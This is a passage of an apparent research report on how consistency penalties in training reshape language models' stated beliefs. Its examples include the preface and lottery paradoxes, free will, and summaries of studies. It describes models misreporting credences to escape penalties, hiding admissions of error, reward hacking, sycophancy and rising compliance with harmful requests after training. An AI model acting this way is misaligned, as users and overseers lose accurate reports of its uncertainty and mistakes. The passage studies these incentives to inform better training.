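| Book of 300 claims | The admission of error | 0.02 | 0.000004 |
| Book of 500 claims | Any one claim | 0.80 | 0.0017 |
| 25 theories of consciousness | The denial of any one theory | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Lottery with 1,000 tickets | The belief that one ticket loses | 0.98 | 0.0025 |

The two columns of penalties are on different scales, since the points run from −19 to 1 and the squared error from 0 to 1. Even with the points rescaled to the same range, the penalty for misstating the credence in the book's admission is roughly 1/250 of the penalty for withholding it.

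Moving from 0.951 to 0.949 misleads nobody, but the lottery case is more serious. If a model is 99.9 per cent sure that a ticket will lose but states 0.949, it implies that the ticket has about a one in twenty chance of winning instead of one in a thousand. The squared-error score penalises this by only 0.0025. This is *misreported uncertainty*, a stated credence or verdict that differs from the one the model's other behaviour reveals. The model need not intend to deceive, because training will reinforce the lower number if it happens to score better.

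### Four ways out, seen from outside

A model can therefore escape a penalty by changing its belief, changing only what it reports, withholding a statement or wording it vaguely. All four bring the penalty to zero, so the training score doesn't show which one happened. An examiner can sometimes find out by looking at what the model does when something is at stake.

| Way out | What the model says | What it does in bets and decisions |
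|---|---|---|
| Changing the belief | Gives a lower credence however the examiner asks | Bets and decides in line with the new credence |
| Changing the report | Gives a lower credence where the checker is looking | Bets and decides as it did before |
| Withholding | "I don't know", or nothing | Bets and decides as it did before |
| Vague wording | Something that readers interpret differently | Bets as before once the examiner makes the statement precise |

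This comparison could use the method of Smolin and Wilder, who inferred a model's degree of belief from several kinds of answer. They put the same decision to a model in equivalent forms. For example, acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. They fitted a statistical model to the answers in two forms and used it to predict the answers in a third, which they had held out. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate. An examiner could infer a credence from the bets before and after training and check whether it moved as far as the stated credence did.

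Suppose the model states a probability of 0.949 that a lottery ticket will lose, but will risk 30 points to win 1 by betting that it will. This bet makes sense only for a credence above 30/31, or about 0.968, so the model's report doesn't match its behaviour. The examiner has to infer the belief from the bets alone. Smolin and Wilder's method normally uses stated probabilities to fix the scale, so a change in what the model states would also change the inferred belief.

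Bets won't reveal a change from 0.951 to 0.949, because a model's answers vary by more than that from one run to the next. But across many questions, a penalty that starts at 0.95 should produce an unusual number of stated credences just below 0.95 and a gap just above it. Economists look for tax avoidance in a similar way, by checking whether reported incomes bunch just below a tax threshold.

The difference between belief and report matters because listeners take a plain assertion to express what the speaker believes. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models understand this, using sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert. Twelve models with reasoning switched on accepted such a sentence 53 percentage points more often, on average, when a fictional speaker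 read it from a worksheet than when the speaker asserted it. The increase for an ordinary sentence was 6 points. When a speaker's belief went against her evidence, the models also expected her to assert what she believed.

These judgments were about Robin, so they don't show that models' own assertions follow their beliefs. But they do suggest a problem with a penalty that changes only what a model reports. The model's statements become more like lines from a worksheet, while its users still take them as beliefs.

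Vague wording can score highest. Instead of admitting that the book contains at least one false claim, the model could write "no work of this scope is beyond improvement", which can hardly be false and contradicts nothing. If the grader marks it true, it gets a full point, about fifty times the expected score of the plain admission.

Whether models drift towards vague answers depends on what else the training rewards. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model to win arguments about moral dilemmas and found that the share of indirect answers it gave to people asking for advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent. Those figures come from the model judging its own answers, and a larger judge model found a smaller drop, of 10.6 points. But this training rewarded convincing arguments, whereas a reward for consistency alone does not discourage vagueness.

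### No credit for "I don't know"

Ordinary benchmarks create a similar problem even without a consistency penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models invent facts partly because most tests reward guessing. The researchers asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

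Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model maximises its expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer with a made-up detail. They develop the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

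"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if its credence is above t, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. With t at 0.95, a mistake loses 19 points. Some national exams, including India's JEE, also deduct points for wrong answers.

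The book and lottery examples used this same scoring, and the consistency penalty still removed the admission of error. The remedy gives a model a reason to be honest about each question separately. But the admission is about all the answers together, and the penalty applies whenever the model combines it with them. A developer could adopt the remedy of Kalai and colleagues in full and still, by adding a consistency penalty, teach the model not to admit its mistakes.

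Combining the penalty with the older scoring is worse. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, and an examiner asks the model whether the 300 claims in its book are all correct. The expected score is 0.951 for "no", 0 for "I don't know" and 0.049 for "yes". If a contradiction loses 1 point, which is the size of φ for an inconsistent set, the expected score for "no" falls to −0.049 and "yes" becomes the best answer. The model will say that its book contains no mistakes, although it is 95 per cent sure that there are some.

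Rewarding "I don't know" directly doesn't solve this problem either. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The method seems sensible for the questions it was tested on, which had answers that a program could check. But under the 1 and −19 scoring, the admission of error earns so little that a reward of 0.02 for abstaining would be enough to remove it, even without a consistency penalty.

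### Puzzles that nobody can score

In the book and the lottery, the truth score works weakly against the penalty. It also makes a penalty unnecessary for short lists of claims, because an inconsistent set of fewer than 20 beliefs already loses points under the 1 and −19 scoring. But nobody can mark the claims about free will true or false. A builder is therefore most likely to want a consistency penalty in subjects where no truth score can counteract it.

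If the penalty is the only training signal, the model's starting habits can decide which claim survives. In separate conversations, the earlier model affirmed freedom most often of the three claims and incompatibilism least often. The penalty applies only when the model affirms all three. Because it affirms freedom in most runs, penalised or not, affirming freedom is only weakly associated with the penalty. It often leaves out incompatibilism and is never penalised in those runs, so affirming incompatibilism is more strongly associated with the penalty.

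Simple reinforcement learning adjusts the log-odds of each claim in proportion to how often the model currently fails to affirm it. If we treat the three log-odds as separate quantities and train until the model affirms all three claims only 1 per cent of the time, the rates change as follows:

| Claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 80% | 26% |
| Incompatibilism | 70% | 5% |
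| Freedom | 90% | 79% |

A lead of ten percentage points has become a fivefold difference. If the model had started with 70 per cent for determinism and 80 per cent for incompatibilism, determinism would have dropped to 5 per cent instead, even though the arguments about free will are the same.

This is *premature resolution*, giving up one claim of an unsolved paradox without a reason to think that claim is the false one. A model's habits come largely from its training data, so we can predict that **when a penalty forces a model to resolve an unsolved paradox, the model will tend to give up whichever claim is least common in that data.** This prediction comes from a simplified calculation, not an experiment.

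Some common training methods should produce the same effect. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) describe one in which a model writes three answers to a question and is then trained on the one it gives the highest average probability. They prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes a trait more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and that the effect grows with the number of answers to choose from. They were studying misbehaviour, but the proof applies to any trait, including denying incompatibilism. In their experiments, though, the choice of answer explained less than retraining the model on its own output did, so selection may not be the main mechanism.

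*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a study of models that act as judges, offers indirect support. Several models each gave a verdict, saw the verdicts of six others and could then revise their own. Leaving out ties, 260 of the 270 changes (96.3 per cent) were towards the majority. The majority mainly determined the direction of the changes, most of which would have happened anyway, since the judges also changed their verdicts when asked to look again without seeing the others' votes. The support is only indirect because the judges were shown the majority view rather than learning it from training data, and they were judging answers rather than taking a position on free will.

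The prediction could fail in at least two ways. Human raters may have taught the model to prefer a claim that is rare in the original text. Or the model may learn to say "it's debated", which φ does not penalise.

We could test the prediction by recording how often a model affirms each claim in several such puzzles, then adding a penalty for inconsistency and seeing which claims it drops. We could then repeat the test on a copy of the original model trained on extra text favouring a different claim. If that text repeated the claim without new arguments, and the model dropped a different claim than before, the penalty would be rewarding popularity.

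### What can be said for penalties

None of this shows that consistency penalties are a bad idea in general. Most contradictions people find in language models are probably mistakes, such as changing an answer to please a user, which Pres and colleagues want to remove. No coherent thinker could defend them, because nobody can coherently have a credence above 0.5 in both a statement and its negation. So a penalty of any size for giving opposite answers to the same question in the same circumstances never punishes a coherent thinker.

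*Who Flips?* (2026) challenged each correct answer from seven frontier models with an argument for a wrong option. Depending on the subject, the models abandoned between 20.9 and 80.8 per cent of their correct answers. The study didn't challenge wrong answers, so it didn't measure how often an argument would lead a model to the right one. Changing one's mind after an argument also differs from holding two contradictory beliefs at once. But a model that gives up so many correct answers evidently doesn't hold most of them for good reasons, and the preface paradox would be an odd defence of its contradictions.

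This defence works best for intermittent mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake every time is consistent, so the penalty doesn't correct the mistake. Africa and Mani expect training for consistency to suppress bad behaviour that is fragile and to strengthen bad behaviour that is stable. The defence also doesn't extend from pairs of opposite answers to long lists of probable answers, where all the doubts can be reasonable.

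Another defence is that discomfort with contradictions drives inquiry. Russell's paradox led mathematicians to rebuild set theory, which they would have had less reason to do if they had been content to live with the contradiction. A philosopher who feels no pressure to give up one of determinism, incompatibilism and freedom may never notice that she is using "freely" in two senses.

This is right about people who can respond to the pressure by working on the problem. It may also be right about a model that has room to reason before it answers, if someone checks the quality of the reasoning. The penalty then encourages the model to look for a distinction that resolves the conflict. But an invented distinction removes the penalty just as well as a real one. A model could say that people act "freely" in one conversation and "truly freely" in another, without explaining either term. If a trainer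 grades only the final verdicts, changing a verdict is easier than finding out which claim is false. Mathematicians didn't need a penalty to work on Russell's paradox, since they only had to know about the contradiction and want to understand it.

Pres and colleagues also think that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behaviour would be easier to audit. That is a good reason to penalise inconsistency between what a model reports and what it does. One of their proposals scores the model's stated confidence against how often it is right over repeated attempts at the same question. This score would discourage a model from stating 0.949 for a ticket that loses 999 times in a thousand. As they acknowledge, the method requires an outside source of correct answers, so it works for history and arithmetic but not for free will.

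The remaining defence is that a moderate weight will leave well-supported beliefs alone. The figures for the book and the lottery partly support this. A penalty of 0.1 is too small to remove any belief from the thousand-ticket lottery, where the least valuable belief is worth 0.98, from the 25 theories, where the least valuable is worth 0.20, or from the book of 500 claims. But it does remove the admission of error from the book of 300 claims, because that belief is only just above the threshold. The defence holds when a truth score applies and every belief in the set is worth more than the penalty. A builder would have to know the model's credences to be sure that it holds.

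Without a truth score, no weight is moderate in this sense, because nothing counteracts even a tiny penalty. A builder can partly counteract it by also penalising the model for drifting from its starting answers. If the model loses one point for a contradiction and one point for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence from those answers, it scores best by affirming all three free will claims about 27 per cent of the time, down from 50. The other combinations all become more common by the same factor, so the penalty does less to favour one solution over another. But the drift penalty protects whatever the model said before the training, whether a belief has good arguments behind it or is merely the one the model read most often.

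## What consistency training has done to models

The predictions about what a consistency penalty rewards come from calculations on hypothetical models. Researchers have also run experiments on real models, but "consistency" means something different in almost every experiment. A model may count as consistent because it gives the same verdict when the options are reordered, because it gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, or because its probabilities don't contradict one another. Training that improves one kind of consistency can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

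### Training a model to win arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, by rewarding good arguments rather than consistency. They hoped that a model that argues well would also judge well, and measured its consistency afterwards.

The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model found the dilemmas and translated each into logic, as a description of the situation and two duties. A solver then checked that the situation allowed either duty but not both, so that the three statements were inconsistent together. It accepted 156 of 185 candidates. But the solver can check only the translation. In the worked example given to the larger model, a man steals bread for a starving child. The description of the situation already includes the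 theft, which contradicts his duty not to steal, so the example would fail the solver's test.

The small model argued each dilemma from five ethical theories, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. For each theory, it wrote eight answers to the dilemma, compared them in pairs, and judged which was better argued, seeing each pair in both orders. Training then reinforced the winning answers. The reward did not depend on whether the model's Kantian and utilitarian verdicts agreed, or on whether either was right.

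The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside its training. They compared it with the untrained version, both as it was and with four worked examples added to its prompt:

| Percentage of cases in which the model | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four chosen examples | Untrained, with four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous case when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
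| Recognises an ambiguous case as ambiguous | 16.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| Sides with both parties to the same quarrel | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Answers a request for advice indirectly | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

The training made the model's verdicts steadier but did not improve its judgment. The trained model did slightly worse on the fables, the only test in which every question had a clearly right answer. When it read each side's account of a quarrel in turn, it sided with both narrators almost as often as before. Telling both parties that they are in the right is a more troubling inconsistency than being swayed by the order of the options.

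The figures for framing come from the model scoring its own answers. A larger model rescored the same answers and classified far more of them as accepting the user's framing, 54.3 per cent before training and 58.6 per cent after. Acceptance rose after training in both sets of scores.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to reach them from the premises in the user's question, because those are the easiest to use. They have not tested this. If they are right, an examiner could easily miss the effect in philosophy. A user who writes "since physics has shown that everything is determined, can I blame my brother?" might get a firm no, while a user who takes free will for granted might get a firm yes. Changing the order of the options in either conversation would not reveal the inconsistency.

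After training, the model recognised ambiguity slightly more often (in 19.1 per cent of cases, up from 16.0), which counts against the idea that pressure to be decisive always makes a model resolve hard questions too early. Calling more cases ambiguous might explain some of the 7.7-point fall in changed verdicts, but the 3.1-point increase is too small to explain all of it. However, the training rewarded the model for arguing well from whichever theory the prompt assigned, and the model never had to settle on one. A penalty that forces a choice among determinism, incompatibilism and freedom could have a different effect.

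The model mainly learned a style. "Must" and "should" became much more common in its answers, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. When it judged answers, it rewarded "must" and "should" more than any other language feature the researchers measured. The change was similar under all five theories, so the training did not turn the model into a Kantian or a utilitarian.

Putting four chosen examples in the prompt made verdicts more stable than training did. But with those examples, the untrained model called 32 of 587 easy cases irresolvable, compared with 5 when it had no examples and 103 when it had four random ones. A model that answers "irresolvable" in both orders has not changed its verdict, so some of this stability may come only from not taking a side.

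The stability gained from training was also limited to one task. When the trained model judged which of two arguments was better, their order changed its choice in 38.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.9 per cent before training. This fits the earlier result with Llama 2, where training on one logical rule did not improve consistency with the others and could reduce it.

The researchers trained each version of the model only once, at a single size, but they did train two variants, one on invented dilemmas and one in which the reward also shaped the model's private reasoning. Both variants gave steadier verdicts after training but showed no better judgment, and both sided with the narrator more often than the main version did.

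### Training models to agree with themselves

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, did train for consistency. To see what it does to bad behaviour, they first gave a model a fault on purpose, then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. They did this in more than 600 runs, with seven open models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The faults were:

- *Reward hacking*: exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded, for example by writing a program that works only on the test cases.
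- *Emergent misalignment*: giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about one, such as risky investments.
- *Spurious correlation*: relying on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance.
- *Sycophancy*: agreeing with a user who has made a mistake, such as one who thinks that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

In five of the methods, the model produces its own training answers. For example, it may pick the answer it is most confident in, keep only answers that stay the same in another format, or revise its first draft. The other two methods train the model to respond to a leading question as it would to a neutral one, by matching either its words or its internal activity.

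| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Average change when matching internal activity | Average change when matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

After consistency training, two faults usually became less common, sycophancy usually became more common, and reliance on irrelevant cues was as likely to increase as to decrease. Because the size of the effect varied so much between runs, Africa and Mani mostly count how often a fault became less common, not by how much.

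They think sycophancy grew because the sycophantic answers were already consistent. These answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. To measure this, they compared the training answers that a small and a large version of Llama gave to the same questions. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence, because two models can disagree even if each answers the same way every time.

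The effect also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without further training, but barely changed in versions already trained on human feedback. Earlier studies had used the two matching methods to make models *less* sycophantic. Africa and Mani explain that those models mostly gave sound answers to the neutral question, so they improved by learning to copy these answers elsewhere. Their own models often gave a sycophantic answer even to the neutral question. In philosophy a trainer cannot check which of these situations applies, because nobody knows whether the model's answer to a neutral question about free will is sound.

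As a control, the researchers retrained four of the models on a single answer to each question, without choosing among several or revising any. Reward hacking became rarer in 70 per cent of these runs, which is partly why they think retraining on a model's own output matters more than the choice of answer. Sycophancy stayed about the same in the control (−0.7 points), but rose by 4.2 points when the model trained on its most confident answers and by 7.8 points when it trained on its revised drafts. Favouring some answers over others may therefore matter most for a fault like sycophancy, which resembles a settled opinion. The evidence is thin, because only one method differed from the control by a statistically significant amount.

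Consistency training also had the side effect of making models comply more with harmful requests. Their average score on a test of this compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the focus on consistency may not be the cause.

Africa and Mani advise removing sycophancy before this kind of training and testing for faults again afterwards. They induced the faults in their models artificially, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise on their own. They also relied on other language models to judge much of the behaviour, and ran the largest models only once in each condition. In those runs, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased, whereas in smaller models reward hacking decreased.

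All seven methods compare answers to essentially the same question. By this standard, a model that affirms determinism, incompatibilism and freedom every time, in every format, is consistent. So is an author who always says that her book contains mistakes. Such training should therefore leave both sets of answers unchanged or make them firmer. φ would penalise both, because it compares answers to different questions.

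### Repairing definitions

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one defines a concept, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. The models followed instructions and were not trained, but the game shows what happens when a model has to remove one conflict after another.

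Each round starts with a small inconsistent set. For example:

1. A game is an activity done for fun.
2. A stressed professional poker player isn't playing for fun.
3. Poker is still a game when she plays it.

The repairing model has to change the first statement. In one version of the experiment, three models from different companies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) took turns at random for 50 rounds on each of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "lie" and "sandwich". In another, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds.

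Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Judged by Opus, the definitions' accuracy improved a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while their conciseness fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The models were instructed not to just list exceptions, but the later definitions increasingly looked like lists. Opus accepted 48 per cent of the counterexamples as valid in the first round and 9 per cent in the last.

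I think the rules of the game explain much of this. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium can reject a counterexample as well as amend a principle. The repairing model could only amend its definition, so by the end more than nine in ten repairs answered an objection that the judge thought mistaken. In one case the definition of "neighbour" required people to live close together, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. All the judges said that two miles can be close in the countryside, so the definition needed no repair. A consistency penalty that rewards any repair has the same defect, since it pushes the model to change something even when the conflict isn't real.

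Some definitions never settled. In each ten-round game on "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, came and went about four times. The definition of forgiveness, by contrast, nearly always kept the requirement of giving up resentment. The models gave no better counterexamples when they could see the earlier rounds than when they saw only the current definition.

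Five people, three of them graduate students in philosophy, rated 60 of the counterexamples. They accepted 32 per cent on average, compared with 60 per cent for Opus, so even the low validity figures are probably too high. They also disagreed with one another about as much as they disagreed with Opus. For example, they could not agree on whether a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again" is a counterexample to defining an accusation as saying that someone did something wrong. Only Opus rated the definitions themselves. Drucker and Mahowald point out that human philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but they did not have people play the game for comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and better ones might go longer before they start accumulating exceptions.

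### Incoherence as a sign of error

These results suggest that consistency is a poor guide to truth, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) offers contrary evidence from consistency among credences. It tests whether models obey the *law of total probability*, which connects a direct answer to a question with the answers to its parts.

One of his examples concerns whether a textile plant will close. The model reads reports from several sources, including a newspaper that may be careful or careless. Given the evidence, the newspaper has a probability of 0.258 of being careful. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Overall, then, the probability that it closes is

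0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven frontier models for each of these numbers in separate conversations, then compared the direct answer with the one worked out from the parts. Every question had an exact answer, so he could measure each model's coherence and accuracy separately.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest average gap, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near one half. In simple problems that gave a model all the relevant numbers, its answers almost always agreed. The gaps were largest when the model had to turn phrases such as "almost always correct" into numbers and when the question depended on several linked claims.

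In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the one implied by its parts went with larger errors. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, and direct answers with large gaps were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small gaps. Potash points out that part of this is automatic. If a model's direct answer is 0.5 and its answers to the parts imply 0.3, at least one of those figures is wrong by 0.1 or more, whatever the truth is. The gap is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer.

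A gap between the two figures doesn't show which one to correct. The figure worked out from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64 per cent of the 25 cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large gap, but in only 28 per cent of the 32 such cases for Haiku. Always moving the direct answer to match the parts would therefore improve Gemini's answer more often than not, but would usually make Haiku's worse. Moving both figures part of the way would avoid choosing between them, as lowering all three credences did for the free will claims.

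Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that change with the wording from gaps that persist. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's stayed the same. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. I expect training a model to answer every wording alike would have the same limitation, because it would make each answer more stable without making the answers to different questions consistent with each other.

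More reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. When the same model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than about another, its answers were no more coherent.

The law of total probability applies to philosophy as well. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in determinism, and thinks people have a 0.4 chance of acting freely if determinism is true and a 0.9 chance if it is false. Its credence that people sometimes act freely should then be 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. If it says 0.9, its credences are inconsistent, and an examiner can see this without a theory of free will. But the correlation between inconsistency and error comes from questions with known answers, such as whether a factory will close or a pump will fail.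 For free will, we know only that the credences are inconsistent, and correcting them might not bring the model closer to the truth.

Potash's models had received no special training to obey the law. LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system that is penalised in training for assigning inconsistent probabilities to the explanations it considers. Such a penalty has an advantage over φ because it depends on how the model's credences relate to each other, not on which statements the model accepts outright.

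### Larger models and steadier beliefs

A coherent thinker must also update her credences by Bayes' theorem when she learns something. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this, using short texts. In one, a speaker says they prefer reading social observers, and the model then predicts whether their favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. If the model rates this statement as three times as likely from an Austen fan as from a Shakespeare fan, Bayes' theorem requires its odds on Austen to triple after reading it.

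Imran and colleagues compared how much models changed their beliefs with how much Bayes' theorem required them to change, across 6,460 combinations of authors, evidence and so on. The correlation between the two was 0.48 for the smallest model they list, a version of GPT-2, and 0.74 for the largest, a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, the correlation rose closely with model size (r = 0.906). Models with higher correlations also did better on four of six standard tests of ability.

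However, every model changed its credences too little. When the odds should have tripled, the Qwen model would typically have raised them by a factor of only about 1.7. Correlation does not penalise this, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score perfectly. The study also left out models trained for conversation and anything near the size of today's frontier models. It supports the idea that coherence and ability grow together, but size could produce both without either causing the other.

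Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Earlier tests had not separated keeping the same belief throughout a conversation from answering correctly, so the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions on which any choice is correct. These resemble philosophical questions more than arithmetic does, because an examiner can check whether the model stands by its choice without deciding which choice is best.

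Further training on code and mathematics helped make models' beliefs more consistent. But these models also made more logical errors, and Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and consistency on the surface don't necessarily go together. This makes it harder to judge a model by looking for contradictions in its text. A model could keep a steady view of free will and still draw a bad inference from it, and a checker that read only the finished text might mistake the bad inference for a change of mind.

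*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes training that aims directly at steady beliefs. When a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first and then settle. The training teaches the model to satisfy certain rules of probability from its first answer. Under these rules, which come from the mathematics of martingales, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, so if she expects to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident now.

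But a model that always gave free will a credence of 0.9 would also satisfy that rule, whether or not 0.9 was reasonable. A stable credence helps an examiner work out what the model believes, but it doesn't justify the belief.

### Testing the preface directly

None of these studies trained a model on preface, lottery, sorites or liar sets. Bae's experiment is the closest in subject, but it tested how models label circular statements about truth and involved no training. So only the arithmetic supports the prediction that a penalty would remove an author's admission of error.

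The experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could choose 300 factual questions that a model answers correctly about 99 per cent of the time, and then ask it whether all its other answers are correct. She would train one copy of the model with the 1 and −19 scoring and a small penalty for contradictions across the whole set, and another with one of Africa and Mani's methods. If the arithmetic is right, the copy trained with the penalty will no longer answer that some of its answers are wrong, but the other copy still will.

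She would need new questions for the final test, and would have to count the wrong answers before and after training. If the penalised copy no longer made mistakes, it would be correct for it to stop reporting that it did.

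## Scoring that leaves reasonable inconsistency alone

A builder who doesn't want to train away honest admissions of error could score the model's credences, meaning how confident it is in each claim, instead of its verdicts, and penalise only credences that break the laws of probability. For puzzles where those laws still force a choice, such as the heap and the liar, the model may answer "unresolved" if it shows its reasoning. The builder then tests the trained model on some sets of claims where inconsistency is a mistake and others where it isn't. The parts of this procedure come from work on share prices, medical decisions and simple facts. This report combines them, and nobody seems to have tested the combination.

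### Credences as well as verdicts

Suppose the examiner tells the model to state its credence in each claim and to answer yes if that credence is at least 0.6. A model with credences of 0.7 in determinism, 0.6 in incompatibilism and 0.7 in freedom will answer yes three times. Those verdicts can't all be right, but the credences allow for that, since each leaves a 30 or 40 percent chance that the claim is false. The verdicts are still useful as a check, because a yes with a credence of 0.3 means that either the verdict or the credence is wrong.

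Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because a model may have different opinions in different roles. A philosophical examiner should likewise not compare what a model says as a Kantian with what it says when asked for its own view. Andrews also recommends putting each question in several wordings and counting any disagreement between them as incoherence. In philosophy, whoever builds the test has to make sure the wordings mean the same thing, which is difficult with a word like "freely".

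### Penalising a sure loss

If the model has a credence of 0.9 in each of the three free will claims, its doubts add up to only 0.3. Coherence requires a total of at least 1, so the examiner flags the set. With credences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the doubts add up to exactly 1, and the set passes. The earlier function φ gives −1 in both cases if the model affirms all three claims.

A test based on a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 catches every kind of incoherence, including those that adding up doubts misses. It treats each credence as the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. The credences obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can guarantee a profit by buying and selling tickets at those prices. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*.

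Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book:

L(p) = max over stakes b, min over situations, of Σ bᵢ × (tᵢ − pᵢ), where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the credence in claim i, and tᵢ is 1 in situations where the claim is true and 0 where it is false. The stake bᵢ is positive for buying tickets and negative for selling them. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximise profit in the worst situation. Without the limit on total stakes, doubling every bet would double the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no such limit, so it uses Dutch books only as a yes/no test.

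If the credence in each free will claim is 0.9, the bettor sells a third of a ticket on each. She collects 90p and pays out at most 67p, because at most two of the claims are true, so she is sure to make about 23p. For a minimal inconsistent set like this one, where every other combination of true and false is possible, L is (1 − the sum of the doubts) / the number of claims. L is also the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change to any single credence. Here, lowering each credence by about 0.233 brings all three to two thirds.

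| Set of claims | φ if the model affirms them all | Sure loss L |
|---|---|---|
| "It will rain" and "it will not rain", 0.9 each | −1 | 0.40 |
| Three free will claims, 0.9 each | −1 | 0.23 |
| Three free will claims at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 | −1 | 0 |
| 300 independent claims at 0.99, admission of error at 0.951 | −1 | 0 |
| 1,000 lottery tickets, each 0.999 to lose, and one certain to win | −1 | 0 |

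L has no threshold, so it also removes the reward for lowering a credence from 0.951 to 0.949. In the lottery, a model that states a credence of 0.949 that one ticket will lose would even incur a small loss, because the chances of winning across all the tickets would add up to 1.05. Subtracting L from a proper scoring rule keeps the rule proper for a coherent thinker. Her honest credences have the best expected score and a penalty of zero, so no other report can do better.

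The penalty allows almost any credence in the preface's admission of error. An author who is 99 per cent sure of each of her 300 claims can coherently give the admission any credence from 0.01 (if the claims are either all true or all false) to 1, so a model that had become overconfident and gave 0.05 would pass. The examiner can catch this by also asking, for each pair of claims, how likely it is that both are wrong. If the model answers 0.0001 for every pair, as it should for independent claims, coherence requires a credence of at least 0.75 that the book contains a mistake. However, checking every pair in a book of 300 claims takes 44,850 questions.

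Checking a large set of claims for every possible Dutch book quickly becomes impractical, because the number of situations to consider can double with each claim. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) keeps the calculation manageable by limiting the bettor to a few statements at a time. A bettor who may combine three statements finds the conflict about free will but none in the preface, because any three of the preface's claims could be true together.

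### What happens when models train on it

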